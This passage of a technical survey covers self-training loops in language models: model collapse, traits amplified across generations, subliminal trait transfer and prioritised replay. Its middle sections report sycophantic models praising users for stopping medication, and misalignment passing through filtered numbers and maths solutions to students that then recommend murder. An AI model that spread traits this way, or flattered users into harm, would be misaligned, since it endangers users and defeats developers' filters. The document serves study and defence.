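$$e_1\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e_1 \approx 1.64\,e_1.$$

In the control, the $n$th model trains on $n$ times as many labels as the first, all from the latest model. The larger set reduces the new error to $e_1/n$, but there are no old labels to dilute it further. The total error is $e_1(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n)$, which grows slowly but without limit.

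| Expected error, as a multiple of the first model's | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest data only | 10 | 100 |
| Newest data only, enlarged set | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data kept | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The first model's error, $E_1$, has a coefficient of 1 under every rule. Keeping the data divides the weight of an error introduced in the second generation by two and one introduced in the tenth by ten. But every later batch copies $E_1$, so averaging the batches can't remove it. However many generations of data accumulate, its share of the expected error never falls below about 61%.

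Discarding the first batch doesn't remove the mistake either, because the first model has already passed it on. The share calculation gave the same result with a neutral filter and no outside data. A developer who accumulates data therefore has good reason to check the first batch more carefully than any later one.

Dey and Donoho show that the same pattern holds for a wide family of statistical models when each batch is large. They also simulated a rule that needs less compute, in which the developer stores all the data but trains each model on a random sample the size of one batch. Over 100 generations the error seemed to level off at a higher value than with the full pool, but they could not tell whether it had stopped growing.

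### Whether keeping everything is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict this result. They found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In their simplest case, with $n$ examples of which a fraction $p$ are synthetic, the error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

where $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic labels are from the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below $p^2c^2$.

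With 1% synthetic data, that floor is one ten-thousandth of its value with synthetic data alone. If $c^2$ equals the noise variance $\sigma^2$, the floor matches the ordinary error only at 10,000 examples per input dimension, compared with four at 50% synthetic data.

The two results also come from different setups. Dohmatob and colleagues mostly study a single round of training on data from a source whose quality doesn't depend on the amount of real data. In the accumulating loop, the synthetic labels come from a model trained on the real data, so a larger original batch makes them more accurate. In both analyses, neither averaging nor a larger volume of data removes an error that the synthetic data consistently repeat.

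Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as the training set grew. The researchers expected improvement to eventually stop or become very slow, but the language experiment did not reach that point.

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the keep-everything experiment, argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. They point out that developers don't delete the internet after training a model, so synthetic text is added to human text rather than replacing it. They expect no runaway increase in error for models trained on web data, but they expect some rare cases to disappear and can't say how many or how fast. Their argument is weaker for self-training loops, where the developer decides what to delete. STaR and on-policy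 reinforcement learning routinely discard old outputs, although their checkers and rewards supply information that the theoretical loops lack.

Whether accumulation works also depends on the kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025, *When Models Don't Collapse*) study models whose parameters are set to make the training data as probable as possible. They prove that accumulation keeps the error small, even as the original data become a vanishing fraction of the pool, if small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the outputs and some standard technical conditions hold. The batches need to grow only very slowly with the planned number of generations.

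They also built artificial examples in which accumulation fails by the second round. In one, all the real data lie between 0 and 1, and the first model matches them almost perfectly but assigns a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. The next batch therefore sometimes contains a stray value in that range. This family of models can place an extremely narrow spike on a single point, which makes the stray value so probable that the second model moves a substantial amount of probability to the range around it. Larger batches do not make this less likely.

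Barzilai and Shamir doubt that such a failure could occur without abrupt jumps of this kind, and they think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. In practice, how fast the pool grows may matter more. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention experiments by Martínez and colleagues in which an image model deteriorated despite accumulation, apparently only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the pool already held. At that rate, the original data's share of the pool falls to a third of its previous value every round, and accumulation largely stops protecting early data.

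### What fresh data add

Accumulating data limits the damage, but it can't produce a better model than the best one obtainable from the original data alone. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) prove this for a broad class of loss functions in *From Collapse to Improvement*. Suppose a method learns from the first model's outputs. Averaging its results over every set of outputs that model could have generated gives a second method that needs only the original data and does at least as well. The argument still holds when the original data stays in the pool, because reusing it adds no new information about the world.

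A checker that knows the right answers does add information. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the gains of loops such as STaR.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also calculate the value of fresh real data in a simple model that learns the probabilities of different next words. If the developer discards old data and a fraction $\alpha$ of every batch is fresh, the error with large batches of fixed size settles at

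$$\frac{R_0}{1-(1-\alpha)^2},$$

where $R_0$ is the first model's error. With 10% fresh data this is about 5.3 times $R_0$, and with 50% it is 1.33 times. Accumulation without any fresh data settles at about 1.64 times $R_0$, by Dey and Donoho's result. A loop that discards its data would need about 37% fresh data in every batch to do as well.

If the batches also grow, any constant share of fresh data eventually drives the error to zero. The share can even shrink, for example in proportion to $1/t$ at generation $t$ if the batch size grows in proportion to $t^2$, because the number of fresh examples still rises every round.

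Bakshi and Chakraborty tested these ideas on a GPT-2-style model that wrote film plots. Training only on the latest model's plots made its predictions of real plots much worse, even though the batches grew. Accumulating data prevented most of this decline but did not improve the model. The model improved in one of two settings that added previously unused real plots every round, but the paper is inconsistent about which one.

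### When some forgetting helps

In the regression analysis above, the first model's mistake never fades. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows that it can fade when the model has more parameters than training examples. The paper studies self-distillation, in which the first model learns from noisy labels and each later model trains from scratch on new inputs that the previous model has labelled, with no added noise. The older data are discarded.

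When there are too few examples to determine all its parameters, each new model fits the labels with the smallest weights it can. It therefore loses any part of the previous model that doesn't affect the labels on the new inputs. This resembles the pull towards the base model in iterated learning, except that here the pull is towards zero. Both noise and real knowledge disappear this way, but at different speeds.

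In their main example, the real pattern lies along a single direction in which the inputs vary $s$ times as much as in any other. Let $\tau$ be the ratio of parameters to examples, minus one. Each round multiplies the part of the pattern the model has retained by $s/(s+\tau)$ and divides the squared error from the original noise by $1+\tau$. With $s = 25$ and twice as many parameters as examples, so $\tau = 1$, each round keeps about 96% of the retained pattern and halves that error.

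The total error therefore falls at first and then rises. If the noise variance and the squared length of the true weight vector are both 1, the formulas of Wu and colleagues give an error of 1.07 for the first model and 0.62 after two rounds of self-distillation. By the fifth round the error is 1.18, worse than at the start, and with enough rounds the model forgets everything.

The U-shape appears only because the inputs vary more along the direction of the real pattern than along the others. If they vary equally in all directions, knowledge and noise fade at the same rate. If the analogy with language models holds, a behaviour that many different prompts bring out should last longer than one that few prompts bring out. Wu and colleagues also give a way to estimate from the training data when to stop. *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, a later version of the paper, reports the same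 pattern in experiments with neural networks.

### Repeated rounds in larger language models

Experiments on larger language models have not found a comparable overall gain from unguided repetition. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on their own output for several rounds, varying the prompts and the filtering. Simple repetition improved neither perplexity nor performance on other tasks at any model size. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that successful self-improvement comes more from the knowledge people build into the pipeline than from the model refining itself.

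Guo and colleagues examined in more detail what disappears. In each of ten generations, they restarted from the base model and trained it only on the newest text. They classified sentences into 50 grammatical constructions and measured how much variety remained. With no filter, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Rare irregular verb forms gave way to regular ones, so "wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, but the more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

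Guo and colleagues scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation three, then fell to 0.31 by generation ten. The early rise resembles the benefit of self-distillation, where early rounds remove noise. To test whether noise removal caused it, they ran the loop again from artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose, which counts against that explanation, but the rise was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.54, and the score then fell to 0.33.

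They also compared two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. A random filter left the final score almost unchanged, at 0.33. The other filter used a larger model to choose the passages that worked best for answering questions, drawing consistent conclusions and writing summaries. It raised the score above its starting value, to 0.48 at generation ten, even though the loop still discarded all its old text. The larger model's choices added information about quality from outside the loop, much as an answer key does.

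The quality filter protected rare forms less well. Irregular verb forms declined by 15.3% over the ten generations, compared with 42.7% without a filter. A passage containing "wringed" can still answer a question or support a good summary, so a filter that selects for those qualities is unlikely to reject it.

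## Experiments that followed a trait through successive generations

Roe and colleagues followed particular traits, whereas the collapse experiments measured general qualities of text, such as how predictable it was or how many constructions it used. They trained a model to show one of seven traits, had it write the training data for its successor, and scored each successor for the same trait. The seven were bliss (a gushing, mystical tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chip maker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which they induced with examples of reckless financial advice.

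### Seven traits in restarted loops

Each chain began with a small set of examples of the trait, sometimes fewer than 20. The researchers trained a model on those examples, had it answer questions about everyday dilemmas, and then trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the answers. They used models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

The trait usually held steady or faded. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers. With only a few dozen answers, small changes could reverse the outcome. Superstitious optimism grew in one model when the first training set had 24 examples and each later set had 30 or 40. When the first set had 26, it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation.

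Roe and colleagues reran chains in which a trait had grown, to test how repeatable the growth was. When they kept the first trained model and changed only the random seeds of the later generations, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in 1 of 170. Part of the reason is that a difference of a few examples determined whether the first model had the trait at all. For hopelessness, increasing the number of examples from 14 to 16 raised the first model from 5% to 40% on the trait scale, so a retrained model often had no trait to pass on. Chance also has a large effect in batches this small, as in the share model.

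Web pages increasingly contain text written by language models, so the researchers also tested a loop that resembles pretraining. The model received a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and wrote a free-form document from it. The next copy of the initial model trained on those documents. Only the bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA pessimism traits suited this format. Of 270 runs, 12 amplified the trait. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each generation trained on 30 documents and held steady or faded with 50.

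These 12 cases were somewhat more robust than those in the chat experiments, since several recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate. The researchers chose the grid of settings that the 270 runs cover, so 12 in 270 isn't the probability that a trait will grow in another developer's training loop.

### What preference training adds

The exception was preference training that continued from the previous round's weights. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's responses as preferred over the initial model's, to simulate a provider whose users favour the newest model. Each round of DPO used 40 to 160 such pairs. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, in some runs to an extreme, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely rose. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, unlike in the supervised loops.

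Continuing from the last weights was not enough to amplify a trait. One model that kept training on its own documents without restarts showed no amplification. In the chat format, when the first trained model stayed the same, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 reruns with continued weights and 20 of 30 with restarts.

The mathematics of the two objectives suggests why. Suppose a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own output. Raising the probability of one response lowers that of others, and at the start of the round these changes cancel on average:

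$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0.$$

A model that copies itself therefore has no average direction in which to move, although chance can still shift it.

DPO doesn't have this balance. At the start of a round, the model and its reference are identical, and the update is proportional to $\nabla \log \pi(y^+) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-)$. The preferred responses come from the current model, so their contribution averages to zero, leaving only a push away from the rejected responses, which the initial model wrote. The update therefore strengthens anything that distinguishes the current model from the initial one, including the trait.

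A small calculation shows why restarting matters so much here. Let the trait's odds in the current model be $r$ times its odds in the initial model. Suppose a round of training multiplies the odds in whichever model it starts from by $r^k$, where $k$ measures how strong the training is. Then the new ratio is

$$r_{\text{continue}} = r^{1+k}, \qquad r_{\text{restart}} = r^{k}.$$

If the trait is already more common than in the initial model, continuing makes it more common still for any positive $k$, but restarting does so only if $k$ is greater than 1. With $r = 2$ and $k = 0.5$, four continued rounds raise the ratio to about 33, while four restarted rounds reduce it to about 1.04.

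With unlimited data and training, the DPO formula gives $k = 1/\beta$, which is above 1 for every $\beta$ the researchers tried, so restarting may not prevent growth if each round trains hard enough. Their short runs seem to have stayed well below that limit. They saw growth in only one restarted setup, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset for each round, and the trait stopped growing after the second round.

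Traits also grew when the rejected responses came from the generation just before the one that wrote the preferred responses, rather than from the initial model. In Pang and colleagues' training loop, the same model writes both responses, so a trait grows only if it correlates with correct answers.

| Training | Restart from the initial model | Continue from the last weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, chat answers | Mostly steady or fading; rare, fragile growth | Tested for hopelessness only; growth about as common as with restarts |
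| Supervised, documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No growth in the one model tested |
| DPO | Almost no growth | Growth across many settings, strongest for bliss and superstitious optimism |

### Growth at the cost of coherence

When supervised training amplified a trait, the model's writing usually became incoherent. The superstitious model ended up producing almost nothing but lucky emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies or single words. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because nobody would want to use such a model or train on its text.

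The safeguard is weakest for some of the traits and methods that developers have most reason to worry about. Models with amplified sycophancy stayed superficially fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. Under continued preference training, the judge's coherence scores generally stayed fairly high, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth generation. Users of real products may also reward agreeable answers, so sycophancy could plausibly be reinforced there and grow without obvious damage.

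The obvious remedy is to limit how many preference rounds build on one another, or to restart each round from the initial model. The researchers doubt that providers would restart, because doing so would discard cumulative improvements and limit how far a model could specialise through continual training. The ReST-EM results suggest that restarting may lose less in supervised loops with an answer checker.

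All of this evidence comes from small training sets and single-turn questions, with only 12 test prompts per trait. The starting examples were also unusually extreme, so a weaker trait mixed with ordinary data might behave differently.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The traits in these chains were visible in the text, so a developer could have filtered many of them out. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) showed that such filtering may not be enough. The researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. For each teacher given this kind of instruction, a filter rejected 23% to 38% of the completions for breaking the required format. The researchers then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the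 remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

The result also held for material closer to what a self-training loop produces. In one experiment, teachers wrote short Python programs. The researchers removed every program that named the teacher's favourite animal or tree, then used GPT-4.1 to remove programs with even subtle references to it. Students trained on the remaining programs still acquired their teachers' preferences.

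The researchers also tested a harmful trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then used it as a teacher to generate number sequences. They removed any completion containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

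The experiment closest to a loop such as STaR used worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions with correct answers, and a judge model discarded any that hinted at misalignment. The two filters rejected 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. About 8% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder. Checking answers, even with a strict content filter, therefore doesn't ensure that a generation's training data are free of the faults of the model that wrote them.

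### Why a shared starting point matters

Transfer through number sequences depended on the student and teacher having the same starting weights. GPT-4.1 nano didn't reliably pass its preferences to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another company, or pick up preferences from it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same starting weights, did pass preferences to each other. In small image classifiers, matching the two models' behaviour before the experiment was also enough for transfer. Showing a model the sequences in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect.

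Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. In a simple case, the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes a small step $\Delta$ that makes it like owls more. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix describing how the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. With a squared-error loss, one training step moves the student in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's step is

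$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change, unless that change had no effect on the outputs in question, and it can't move against it. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step towards liking owls, the student will also come to like them slightly more. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change in weights then has different effects on each.

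The theorem covers one very small step and doesn't predict how strong the preference will become after thousands of steps on sampled text. It is still awkward for self-training, because a developer who restarts every generation from the base model gives them all the shared starting point that subliminal learning needs.

Ordinary language can also carry a trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had animal-loving teachers paraphrase sentences and kept only paraphrases that a judge model rated as faithful. After training on paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals, the student of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than the student of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The pattern was similar for eagles, with gains of 11 and 13 points, but the gains for elephants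 and wolves were only two or three points, and there was no significant effect for owls. No human raters checked the paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may explain some of the transfer.

### Whether the effect is an artefact of LoRA

In open models, early demonstrations of subliminal learning relied on LoRA, which limits the number of directions (the rank) that an update to the weights can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank and found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked in the middle and weakened again at high ones. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile product of LoRA settings. If they were right, a developer could avoid the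 problem by training all the weights.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much larger one. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak with that shared rate, but when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%.

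The amount of data explained much of the remaining gap. With 500,000 different sequences, students at every rank and the fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still showed less of the preference than others did after two passes over 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that liking cats is a simple change that accounts for many sequences. A student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the sequences instead, but this gets harder with more examples. Other restrictions on training also strengthened transfer, including penalties that kept the weight changes small. Developers often use such restrictions to prevent forgetting, which could also help an unwanted trait pass to the student.

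*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities (2026)* gives further evidence against the artefact explanation. Students trained on 100,000 number sequences were tested for traits in images. The shift towards the teacher's trait remained positive in 9 of 12 students at rank 64 and 10 of 12 at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher also generated cats more often than the original model.

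LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, although it makes the effect much easier to produce with little data. Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, so a developer who tunes for task performance might see less transfer than they reported.

Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended on the system prompt, a result that the tuning of learning rates doesn't undermine. They trained students on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using the default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen. At rank 32, these students named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the same prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA weights at just the word "Qwen" in that prompt removed most of the effect. Training had apparently tied the preference to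 words that appeared in every example.

### An owl preference over ten generations

All these experiments involved one teacher and one student. The three owl chains of Vo and colleagues show what happens over ten restarted generations.

| Model | Answers naming an owl, default prompt | Internal probe, relative to the teacher | Answers naming an owl, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% | 80% |
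| Generation 1 | 55.6% | about 75% | 1.1% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 57.5% | 0% |

The largest fall came at the first step, when the training data changed from sentences about owls to numbers. After that, the behaviour faded faster than the internal signal, which the probe measures as the shift in a model's activations towards the owl-trained teachers. To avoid circularity, the researchers scored each chain against the teachers from the other two chains.

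With an empty system prompt, owl answers were already rare at generation one, so the zero at generation ten doesn't mean the trait had just died out. The teachers still named owls in 80% of answers under the same prompt, so the test could detect the preference. The findings of Nief and colleagues suggest that the preference stayed hidden, even though the probe still registered it, because the students had probably tied it to the default prompt they trained with.

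The rate of fading is specific to these three chains. Vo and colleagues chose one random seed in advance, but picked the other two because their teachers produced plenty of usable number sequences. The researchers examined eight teachers trained the same way. All eight named an owl in every answer, but the share of their outputs that passed the number filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

The teacher at the bottom of that range started a fourth chain, in which the trait failed to pass on. This teacher mostly answered with words, so only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed the filter. To test whether the small dataset could explain the failure, the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to the same size. The student trained on the smaller dataset named an owl in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% with the full dataset. The lower rate was too close to the base model's for them to be confident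 that any of the preference had passed on. A strict filter can therefore stop a hidden trait from passing on by leaving too little data, but a developer who generated more outputs to replace the rejected ones might lose this protection.

It's unclear whether the preference would eventually disappear. The probe score at generation $k$ was roughly proportional to $k^{-0.11}$, so it fell about 7% each time the number of generations doubled. If this continued, the score would still be 45% of the teacher's at generation 100. A curve that levels off fits the owl answers slightly better than one that falls to zero, but ten connected generations are too few to tell which is right.

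This curve looks like the $n^{-0.1}$ decline calculated earlier for accumulated data, but they have different causes. The earlier decline came from adding 10% outside data to a growing pool, whereas Vo and colleagues discarded every old sequence and added no outside data. Their curve also describes a shift in activations, not the share of outputs with a trait. Nobody has explained why the fading slowed.

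The experiments covered one strong, harmless preference in one model, and the main chains used a single LoRA design. A harmful or more complex trait could fade at a different rate. The experiments also didn't test whether a model that never shows the trait under any prompt can still pass it on.

The owl probe works only for a trait that the evaluator knows about. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, developed a method for finding a trait that nobody has identified. They have the suspect model write datasets for several unrelated tasks and train a separate copy of the base model on each. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes from learning the tasks should vary. The method averages the changes and reduces the directions that vary most. Amplifying the result made models mention the teacher's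 favourite animal in answers about other topics, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no effect on task performance. The method always returns some direction, though, so a person still has to judge whether it represents a trait.

### What restarting and discarding leave in place

If a developer deletes old outputs and restarts every round, traits can pass from one generation to the next only through the newest outputs. Restarting, which keeps traits from passing through the weights, is worthwhile in preference training, where it nearly stopped traits from growing. It does much less against a trait that the latest model already has. With hundreds of examples per generation, visible traits persisted through restarts, and the owl preference was passed on without any visible examples.

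A filter can remove a visible trait, such as the needless code block, if the developer knows to look for it. For a hidden trait, the experiments suggest that transmission depends on whether the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it share starting weights. Training on data from a model with unrelated starting weights, or distilling the outputs into a differently initialised model, would probably pass on much less of the trait. Restarting from the same base model keeps the starting weights the same.

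None of these experiments tested a hidden trait in a loop that accumulates data, or over many generations in a loop that continues training from its last weights. Accumulating data would keep the first teacher's sequences in every later training set, so there is little reason to expect the trait to fade faster than Vo and colleagues saw.

The results also affect how a developer should respond to a fault discovered late. Suppose a model becomes misaligned in generation three and the developer notices in generation six. Retraining the base model on generation six's outputs could bring the fault back, even if every output looks harmless. It would be safer to retrain on data written before generation three or by a model outside the chain.

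## Choosing which old data to train on again

A developer who keeps old outputs must also decide how often to train on each one. In the calculations so far, every stored output had the same chance of being used. With a selection rule, the developer can instead train constantly on one output from generation one and never use thousands of others from the same batch. Researchers call training on stored examples again "replay" and the store a "replay buffer".

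### Prioritised replay

The technique comes from reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by acting, such as those that play video games. The simplest of these programs use each experience for one update and then discard it. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, describe two drawbacks. Consecutive experiences resemble each other, which many training algorithms handle badly, and the programs soon forget rare experiences that would be useful later.

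A replay buffer helps with both. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, stored its last million transitions. Each transition records a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. DQN trained on 32 randomly chosen transitions after every four new ones, so it used each transition eight times on average.

Random choice works poorly when useful experiences are rare. Schaul and colleagues give the example of an artificial task that pays a reward only after $n$ correct actions in a row. A random player succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, so the buffer fills with near-identical failures. They proposed replaying surprising transitions more often, and measured surprise by the temporal-difference error:

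$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the program predicts from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward it received, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A large error in either direction means the prediction was wrong. The priority of transition $i$ is $p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every transition available, and the probability of choosing it is

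$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every transition is equally likely to be sampled. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value Schaul and colleagues used for this version, a transition with ten times the priority of another is sampled about four times as often.

Choosing this way biases learning, because surprising events become more common in training than in the game. To correct for this, the program multiplies each update by a weight,

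$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions, and then divides all the weights by the largest one. With $\beta = 1$, a transition that comes up four times as often gets a quarter of the weight, so its total influence is the same as under random replay. Schaul and colleagues started $\beta$ at 0.4 and raised it to 1 by the end of training. At 0.4, the transition with ten times the priority still has about 2.3 times the influence.

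Their program beat the version with random replay on 41 of 49 Atari games, but Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, describe the results of follow-up studies as mixed. In their own experiments on small problems where the program had to choose actions, no prioritised method consistently beat random replay. When they used a neural network to predict rewards, the simplest prioritised method made the prediction errors rise early in training, perhaps because it replayed a few transitions too often.

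### How a high priority keeps an early episode in use

Recalculating every priority after every update would take a lot of computation, so the program updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. A transition whose error was small at first may therefore stay unused until it leaves the buffer, even if the program could now learn from it. The program replays a transition with a large error many times, because errors shrink slowly in a neural network. If the reward was partly random, the error may never settle near zero.

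In language-model training, the priority may never change, because some rules base it on the reward, which is fixed once the model has written the response. Suppose an early model solves a hard problem and adds a needless code block. The solution keeps its high priority while it stays in the buffer, and each replay makes the code block more likely again, even after later models have learned to solve the problem without one.

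### Why old outputs go stale

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FreshPER, which is designed to limit this problem. FreshPER reuses old outputs because generating new ones takes a lot of resources. For example, training a model to answer questions with a search engine can take over 5,000 searches for one batch of 128 questions.

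The difficulty is that the stored responses come from an earlier model, $\pi_\mu$, while training updates the current model, $\pi_\theta$. The importance ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_\mu(y \mid x)$ corrects for this by giving more weight to responses that the current model is more likely to write. As the two models diverge, a few responses get very large weights and most get weights close to zero. The effective sample size is the number of fresh responses that would give an equally precise estimate. For $n$ stored responses, it is

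$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)}.$$

The ratio averages 1 over the old model's responses, so $1 + \mathrm{Var}(\rho)$ equals the average of $\rho^2$ over those responses. That is the same as the average of $\rho$ over the current model's responses, which is at least $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the average of $\log \rho$ over the current model's responses. This $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Therefore

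$$\mathrm{ESS} \le n\,e^{-D}.$$

A thousand old responses are worth at most 368 fresh ones at a divergence of 1, and at most 50 at a divergence of 3.

Ma and colleagues then assume that the divergence grows in proportion to the number of training steps $\Delta$ since the model wrote the response, so that $D \approx \Delta/\tau$. They call this a heuristic. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. If training moved the weights steadily in one direction, old data would lose value more slowly than the rule assumes at first, and faster later.

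FreshPER multiplies each response's base priority by the resulting decay factor:

$$p_i = p_i^{\mathrm{base}}\, e^{-\Delta_i/\tau}.$$

In the experiments, the base priority is the size of the reward plus a small constant. Suppose $\tau$ is 100 steps and an old episode has ten times the base priority of a fresh one. Their priorities are equal when $10\,e^{-\Delta/100} = 1$, or after $100 \ln 10 \approx 230$ steps. After about 460 steps, the old episode has a tenth of the fresh one's priority. Without the decay, the old episode would keep ten times the fresh one's priority until it left the buffer.

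Effective sample size measures how well old responses represent what the current model would write. It doesn't measure their quality, so it can't show which stale solutions are correct or which fresh ones contain bad habits.

### What age decay achieved

Ma and colleagues compared FreshPER with training without replay and with standard prioritised replay, which uses the same base priority as FreshPER but no age decay. They tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the best score each method reached during training. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, which they score from −1 to 3. In FrozenLake, the model must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes.

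| Task | No replay | Prioritised, no age decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, described in text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, shown as images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
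| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

FreshPER had the best score on all seven tasks, with gains over no replay of 46% on the search questions, 133% on the image version of FrozenLake and 367% on simple Sokoban. Prioritised replay without age decay did worse than no replay on every task. Ma and colleagues conclude that old responses with high priorities kept dominating training after they had stopped being useful.

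Several details weaken that conclusion. The settings list only one random seed, and results varied between runs. The score on text FrozenLake was 0.305 in the main results but 0.266 in a later test, apparently with the same settings. According to the paper's appendix, standard prioritised replay also used the correction weights and FreshPER did not, so the two methods differ in more than age decay. Adding the weights to FreshPER did no harm on text FrozenLake, but Ma and colleagues report no such test on the other tasks.

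The decay was also slow relative to the length of the runs. The default $\tau$ was 500 steps, and training on the image tasks lasted only 100. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a response from the start of a run would still be sampled 89% as often at the end as a fresh one with the same base priority. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain the rise in success on the image version of FrozenLake from 25% to 63%.

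The best value of $\tau$ depended on the task. On simple Sokoban, the score was 2.30 with $\tau = 500$, 1.50 with 1,000 and −0.90 with 1,500, which was about the same as with no decay. On text FrozenLake, 1,000 worked best. There was little for replay to improve when the model could already do the task, as with grade-school mathematics problems that it solved more than 93% of the time before training.

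For the smallest models, Ma and colleagues also switched off the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, because it worked badly with stale data. That penalty helps preserve the reference model's behaviour, so a developer who does the same replays recent successes but loses some protection for older behaviour, including behaviour the task doesn't reward.

### Replaying single responses for ten steps

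A strict age limit is simpler than gradual decay. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) deletes each stored response once it is ten training steps old. Each update uses all the fresh responses plus about half as many old ones.

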